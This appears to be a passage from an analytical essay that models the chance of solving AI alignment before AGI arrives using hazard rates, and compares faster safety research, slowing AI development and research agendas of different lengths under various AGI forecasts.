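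The model may also be wrong to assume that everything learned from today's systems will keep protecting people from stronger ones. If half of that knowledge no longer applied by the end of the period, pausing for a year and moving research computing power to safety would leave a risk of about 31 percent instead of 15. Anthropic's finding that alignment training often generalises poorly makes some loss seem likely. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, go further, arguing that people must solve alignment on the first critical try. If so, it would be better to model alignment as either solved before AGI arrives or not.

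The measurements that companies have started to publish don't settle this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. These would help a regulator enforce a limit on the speed of development, but they measure the effort put into safety rather than how much that effort reduces the danger. A rough first estimate of the reduction might come from giving successive models the same tests for serious misbehaviour and recording how much safety research went into each. But it would cover only the models people can safely test, and three quarters of the hazard in the 18-month scenario comes in the last three months.

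## Using the answer to choose between plans

A rough estimate of the chance that alignment comes first can still help people choose between plans, because the choice depends on how much each plan would change that chance. Suppose alignment has a constant hazard of 3 percent a year and AGI a constant hazard of 20 percent, which puts AGI five years away on average. The chance that alignment comes first, P, is 3/23, or 13 percent.

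Doubling alignment's hazard gives P = 6/26, and halving AGI's gives P = 3/13. Both are 23 percent, since P depends only on the ratio of the two hazards, but the plans differ in timing. With faster alignment research, the first of the two events comes after 3.8 years on average, and alignment has a 21 percent chance of being solved within ten years and before AGI. With slower AI development, the average is 7.7 years and the chance is 17 percent.

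### What a small change is worth

Most plans would change a hazard by much less than a factor of two. Let r be the odds that alignment comes first, h_S/h_A. Then P = r/(1 + r), and differentiating gives

dP/dr = 1/(1 + r)²

If a plan changes r by a small proportion, dr/r, the change in P is

dP = r/(1 + r)² · dr/r = P(1 − P) · dr/r

Raising alignment's hazard by 1 percent, or lowering AGI's by 1 percent, adds about P(1 − P) percentage points, which is largest when P is 50 percent. A 10 percent increase in alignment's hazard adds 2.4 points when P is 50 percent, 1.1 points when P is 13 percent and only 0.1 when P is 1 percent. Extra effort changes which comes first only when the two would arrive close together. If P is near zero, AGI usually arrives long before alignment is solved, and if P is near one, alignment would probably have been solved first anyway.

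Eliezer Yudkowsky prefers to count in log odds, according to *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022). On that scale, doubling alignment's hazard adds the same amount whatever P is. Counting this way may help people stay motivated when the odds are terrible, but it doesn't show the size of the benefit. The same doubling adds one percentage point if P starts at 1 percent and 17 if P starts at 50 percent.

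Faster research and slower AI development count equally in the formula, but they don't cost the same. Suppose $100 million could buy either a 10 percent increase in alignment's hazard or a 2 percent cut in AGI's. Research would add 1.1 percentage points to P, and delay only 0.2. But a binding agreement between governments might halve AGI's hazard and add ten points, possibly more than any research budget could. If research speed grows with the square root of spending, doubling the speed takes four times the money. A funder should spend on whichever plan gives the larger proportional change per dollar, and switch when diminishing returns make the other plan better. Delay also has harms that P leaves out, such as cures that arrive later.

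The symmetry can also break if alignment's hazard changes over time. Suppose it starts at 3 percent and rises by one percentage point a year, while AGI's stays at 20 percent. P is then 24 percent. Doubling alignment's hazard in every year raises P to 37 percent, but halving AGI's raises it to 44 percent, because delaying AGI adds later years, when alignment's hazard is higher. As with the shared speed-ups considered earlier, this advantage disappears if alignment's hazard rises only because researchers are learning. It would also shrink if researchers need more capable models to study and the delay holds those back.

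### Which futures to plan for

In this example, AGI is five years away on average, but the average changes once we know whether AGI or a solution to alignment came first. With constant hazards, the time until the first event doesn't depend on which event it is, so it averages 1/0.23, or 4.3, years in either case. If AGI comes first, that is its average arrival time. If alignment is solved first, AGI is still five years away on average at that point, because its hazard hasn't changed, so it arrives after 9.3 years on average.

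Some people conclude that they should plan as if AGI were further away than they expect. They reason that their plans won't have mattered if alignment fails, so they should choose plans that suit the futures where it succeeds. Ladish makes a related argument with the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly should stop trying to limit the damage, work out which cards could still win the game, and play as if they will draw one of them.

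One objection is that this neglects the likelier futures. AGI has an 87 percent chance of coming first and a 70 percent chance of arriving within six years, so a plan that helps only later than that will probably be too late. Several people who commented on Ladish's essay also doubted the comparison with cards, because a player can work out which cards would help, but nobody knows all the ways alignment might succeed. One commenter added that if you're only hoping the next few turns go better than you expect, you should usually play for the best average result. Hoping for a late AGI is much like hoping for better turns.

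Ladish replies that people shouldn't assume something is true just because it is comfortable. They can still work on something unlikely if every successful plan would need it.

We can partly settle this by finding the AGI dates at which extra research would help most. If AGI arrives after t years, the chance that alignment is already solved is 1 − e^(−0.03t). Raising the hazard rate for solving alignment, 0.03 per year, by 1 percent adds about 0.03t · e^(−0.03t) percentage points to that chance. Multiplying this gain by the probability density of AGI's arrival, 0.2e^(−0.2t), gives weights proportional to t · e^(−0.23t). The average AGI date under these weights is 2/0.23, or about 8.7, years from now.

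Planning for a later AGI is nearly right in this example because extra research has longer to work, not because failed futures can be ignored. About 32 percent of the benefit of research that starts helping now still comes from futures where AGI arrives within five years, and a plan that ignored those futures would give up that benefit.

In futures where alignment succeeds, AGI may also arrive late because people delayed it. Lifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, put the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe from AI at about 50 percent: 10 points from alignment turning out to be fairly easy, 20 from hard technical work without much help from governments, and 20 from hard technical work combined with coordination to slow AI down. On those figures, two-fifths of the successes involve a deliberate slowdown, so a researcher who plans on having nine years before AGI is partly relying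 on other people to delay it.

The opposite policy, planning for the earliest plausible date, can be just as unhelpful. At a hazard of 20 percent a year, AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving within about six months. But alignment has less than a 2 percent chance of being solved by then, so a plan built entirely around that deadline would give up nearly all of the available benefit.

It is better to consider several dates and weigh each by its probability and by how much good one could do if it were right. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares how much good one could do if AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. People often argue that early dates deserve more effort because fewer people are preparing for them and the risk of AI takeover is higher. Forethought replies that later dates give people more time to learn, train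 researchers and raise money.

It also estimates how valuable the future would be if people avoided a takeover. Its two estimates are that this future would be 29 and 54 percent more valuable with automation in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. The future would be less valuable with automation in 2045 than in 2035 because authoritarian governments, especially China's, would probably have more influence. Someone who could lower takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore prefer to work on the 2027 case only if they could lower it by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points there. If they think the 2027 case is half as likely as the 2035 case, they would need to lower it by 2.6 to 3.1 points.

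Forethought thinks experienced people who can start work immediately may well meet that bar. Funders probably won't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, and with more time they might be able to hire AIs that do research at about human level. However, Forethought admits that a slightly different model, or repeating the exercise on another day, could have produced different numbers and made the future look most valuable in the 2027 case.

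### Weighing research by when it pays off

The same approach helps in choosing between research agendas. If an agenda will take t years to produce anything useful, we multiply its value by the chance that AGI has not arrived by then. At a hazard of 20 percent a year, that chance is 55 percent after three years and 20 percent after eight. The results of an eight-year agenda must therefore be about 2.7 times as valuable as those of a three-year one for the two to be equally attractive. The factor rises to 3.2 if we also include the 3 percent yearly hazard that somebody else solves alignment first.

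These discounts depend on the shape of the AGI forecast as well as its average. The table compares the constant hazard with the two forecasts used earlier, in which AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time within 3 years (the near forecast) or within 48 years (the distant one).

| Time until the research pays off | AGI hazard of 20 percent a year | AGI within 3 years | AGI within 48 years | Equal weight on 3 and 48 years |
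|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 82% | 67% | 98% | 82% |
| 3 years | 55% | 0% | 94% | 47% |
| 8 years | 20% | 0% | 83% | 42% |

Someone unsure whether the near or distant forecast is right has little reason to prefer a three-year agenda to an eight-year one. Neither helps if the near forecast is right, and there is time for both if the distant one is. Choosing either agenda means giving up the chance to do something useful within a year.

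AI could help some slow agendas finish before AGI arrives. Suppose people work on an eight-year agenda for two years, and AI then makes the work go five times as fast. The remaining six years of work take 1.2 years, so the agenda finishes after 3.2 years. If the hazard of AGI arriving stays at 20 percent a year, the chance of finishing in time rises from 20 to 53 percent. But if AI also multiplies that hazard by five, the chance stays at 20 percent. If AI multiplies the hazard without speeding up the agenda, the chance falls to about 0.2 percent.

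A slow agenda is a much worse bet if AI can't take it over. Conceptual work is often both slow and hard to automate because nobody can quickly check whether an idea is right. People who pursue it could improve its chances by writing down precise questions, examples of good answers and ways to test answers, which AI could then build on. This groundwork is useful within a year or two, even if the whole agenda needs eight years.

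### Do AGI dates matter to alignment strategy?

John Wentworth (2022), in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, argues that timelines usually don't affect which plan to choose. At any time, he says, implementing, testing and deploying the best existing alignment idea would take about 18 months. If AGI is further away than that, researchers should look for better ideas and improve their basic understanding. Training a new researcher takes longer to produce results, so decisions about recruitment depend on whether AGI is more or less than about five years away. He thinks that whether it is 10, 30 or 100 years away changes few decisions, though it may matter a lot to people's chances of survival.

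*Clarifying the kind of timelines work I think is low-importance* also treats it as unimportant whether the chance of AGI by 2050 is one third or two thirds. The formulas show why that can be reasonable. Spread evenly over the 28 years from 2022, those chances imply AGI hazards of 1.4 and 3.9 percent a year. If the hazard for alignment is 3 percent a year, P is 67 percent in the first case and 43 percent in the second. But to be worth choosing over a three-year agenda, an eight-year one would need to be only 1.1 times as valuable in the first case and 1.2 times in the second, so few people would change their research.

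Critics gave several reasons why the date matters more than this. Daniel Paleka replied that the date is closely linked to whether the first dangerous models will resemble current ones. Methods for interpreting today's models might fail completely on a different design. Wentworth agreed that the design matters a great deal, but would rather ask about it directly. Adam Jermyn pointed out that the date can also affect the design. If people could no longer make computer chips, for example, AGI would come later, leaving time for someone to invent a different design.

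Another commenter, jacob_cannell, argued that basic theory comes long before an invention. Scientists had worked out the principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers were testing aircraft. If AGI is less than ten years away, most of the theory that will shape it probably exists already, and it may be unwise to begin a research career that will produce nothing for five years.

Wentworth's most important disagreement for choosing research was with a commenter called sudo, who thought some projects, such as defining what an agent is, produce useful results only after a long period of work. Wentworth replied that good foundational work solves problems that hold back many approaches at once, so it should also produce useful results along the way. He accepted that this was a crux. If he is right, agendas like the eight-year one in the table are less common than they seem.

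Policy choices may depend more on when AGI arrives. When Zach Stein-Perlman raised this, Wentworth asked for examples, and another commenter pointed him to a discussion of AI policy. Wentworth replied that even the decision to buy up all the chip companies would depend only on whether AGI was within about five years, since new companies would enter the market by then.

*Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)* mostly accepts Wentworth's premises but rejects his conclusion. It estimates a 5 percent chance that an AI, perhaps with an unfamiliar design, will start to improve itself explosively within five years. That chance makes mentoring and research that needs many years of sequential work less valuable, and makes it urgent to build secure facilities for testing dangerous models.

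In 2022, most forecasts put AGI well beyond Wentworth's thresholds. By late 2026, some put it within them. AI Futures Project gives a 35 to 65 percent chance of AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Even a hazard of 20 percent a year gives a 26 percent chance of AGI within 18 months and a 63 percent chance within five years. So by Wentworth's reasoning the date now matters, at least to people who take the forecasts of early AGI seriously. But at that hazard there is still a 74 percent chance that AGI takes longer than 18 months, so it doesn't follow that everyone should implement the best existing idea. A field with thousands of people can do that and also pursue plans that need more time, and the forecast can guide how many people work on each.

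Wentworth conceded in the discussion that his 18-month threshold would shrink if AI made it quicker to implement ideas. People could then spend longer looking for better ideas before switching to the best one they have.

### Is a later AGI safer?

Delay raises P, but it also leaves people exposed for longer to dangers that an aligned superintelligence might remove. McAleese compares the two effects, distinguishing state risks, which build up over time, such as nuclear war or an asteroid strike, from step risks, which come with a particular event, such as the creation of superintelligence.

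He uses estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* to put all state risks together at about 0.003 percentage points a year. He guesses that alignment research lowers AI risk by one point a year, roughly 300 times as much. If state risks were the only other dangers, a very long delay would be worthwhile.

The dangers of other new technologies are a better reason to hurry. Ord's estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics and other future technologies add up to about 8 percent over the century, close to his 10 percent for AI. McAleese therefore thinks building superintelligence sooner could reduce total risk if these other dangers are larger than they seem or are growing.

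But whether to delay depends on how much risk another year adds and how much it removes. Spread evenly, a risk of 8 percent a century is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, far below McAleese's figure of one point a year for alignment research. If research has diminishing returns, the gain from delay will eventually fall to that rate. With AI risk starting at 50 percent and halving every ten years, this would take about 53 years. The other dangers may not be spread evenly, though. Forethought suggests that the years just before superintelligence could be unusually dangerous, since AI might make it easier to design a pandemic before it helps to prevent one. In that case, the value of a pause depends on when in AI development it happens.

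McAleese prefers slowing dangerous technologies in general and speeding up protective ones, so that delaying AI does not simply change which danger comes first. He also warns that if computers keep getting cheaper during a delay, many more groups could build superintelligence, including some that can't afford a safety team.

The earlier Metaculus forecasts show the overall effect directly, putting the risk at 50 percent if AGI arrives in the late 2020s and about 15 percent if it arrives after 2040. These are probably the community's forecasts, although the site displays them under the heading "My Prediction". The same heading appears in Metaculus' *Will these countries obtain a nuclear weapon before 2030?* (2024), above eight percentages, from 0.1 to 4, and one annulled entry. Metaculus' *FAQ* explains that community forecasts are medians that give more weight to recent predictions.

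The 50 percent figure may be less reliable than the others. The period from October 2022 to the end of 2024 has exactly the same figure, and both could be starting values that few people changed. The decline after 2030 doesn't depend on either figure.

Lifland's estimates decline much less. He put the risk at 60 percent if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2030, 55 percent in the 2030s, 50 percent from 2040 to 2060, and 45 percent after that. He expected extra time to help most if alignment needs hard technical work, and to make little difference if alignment is easy. He was unsure whether it would help governments coordinate, because the companies leading a later race might care less about safety. In the Metaculus figures, the risk is 12 percentage points lower if AGI arrives between 2040 and 2060 than if it arrives in the 2030s. The difference is 5 points in Lifland's estimates, but neither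 figure measures the effect of a deliberate delay.

### Misreading P, and a better way to report it

When P is low, catastrophe can still be much less likely than AGI coming first, because people might find a method after AGI arrives or manage without one. In the example with hazards of 3 and 20 percent, AGI has an 87 percent chance of coming first. Combining the same AGI dates with the Metaculus figures for risk gives about a 37 percent chance of an existential catastrophe.

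The difference can be far larger. Metaculus forecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the control problem would be solved before weak AGI, but on another Metaculus question, by will_aldred (2024), they gave only a 2 percent chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. Part of the gap comes from the wording, because people could permanently lose control without going extinct, and five years is a short time. Forecasters also have little reason to bet on extinction, since nobody would be left to reward them for being right. Even so, the two answers show that these forecasters don't treat an unsolved problem as certain doom.

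A high P does not mean that AGI will be safe, either. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that researchers have an alignment method before AGI, a 70 percent chance that developers then use it in time, and an 80 percent chance that it works as expected. The chance that all three happen is about 45 percent.

Basing a decision on whether P is above or below one half is also a mistake when an arbitrary input determines the answer. With Davidson's 1/300 as the first-trial probability for AGI, changing alignment's from 1/300 to 1/1000 moved P from 52 to 34 percent. Both alignment inputs are defensible, so anyone whose plan would be reversed by that change doesn't yet have a good reason for it.

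P is more useful when reported as a range, along with which input would change the decision. For example, a funder might be choosing between a three-year agenda and an eight-year one that would be twice as valuable if it finished before AGI. The funder thinks the hazard rate could be 1 to 6 percent a year for solving alignment and 10 to 30 percent a year for AGI.

| | AGI hazard 10% | AGI hazard 20% | AGI hazard 30% |
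|---|---|---|---|
| P, if alignment's hazard is 1% | 9% | 5% | 3% |
| P, if alignment's hazard is 3% | 23% | 13% | 9% |
| P, if alignment's hazard is 6% | 38% | 23% | 17% |
| Value of the eight-year agenda relative to the three-year one | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The funder can choose between the agendas even though the range for P is wide, because the choice depends only on AGI's hazard, as long as we ignore the chance that somebody else solves alignment first. The eight-year agenda is better if 2e^(−5h_A) is greater than 1, which means an AGI hazard below about 14 percent a year. Above that, the three-year agenda is better. The funder could report this threshold along with the estimate of P, which is 13 percent with a range of 3 to 38. More work on how hard alignment is would narrow that range without changing the decision, so the funder should spend any remaining time on the AGI forecast.
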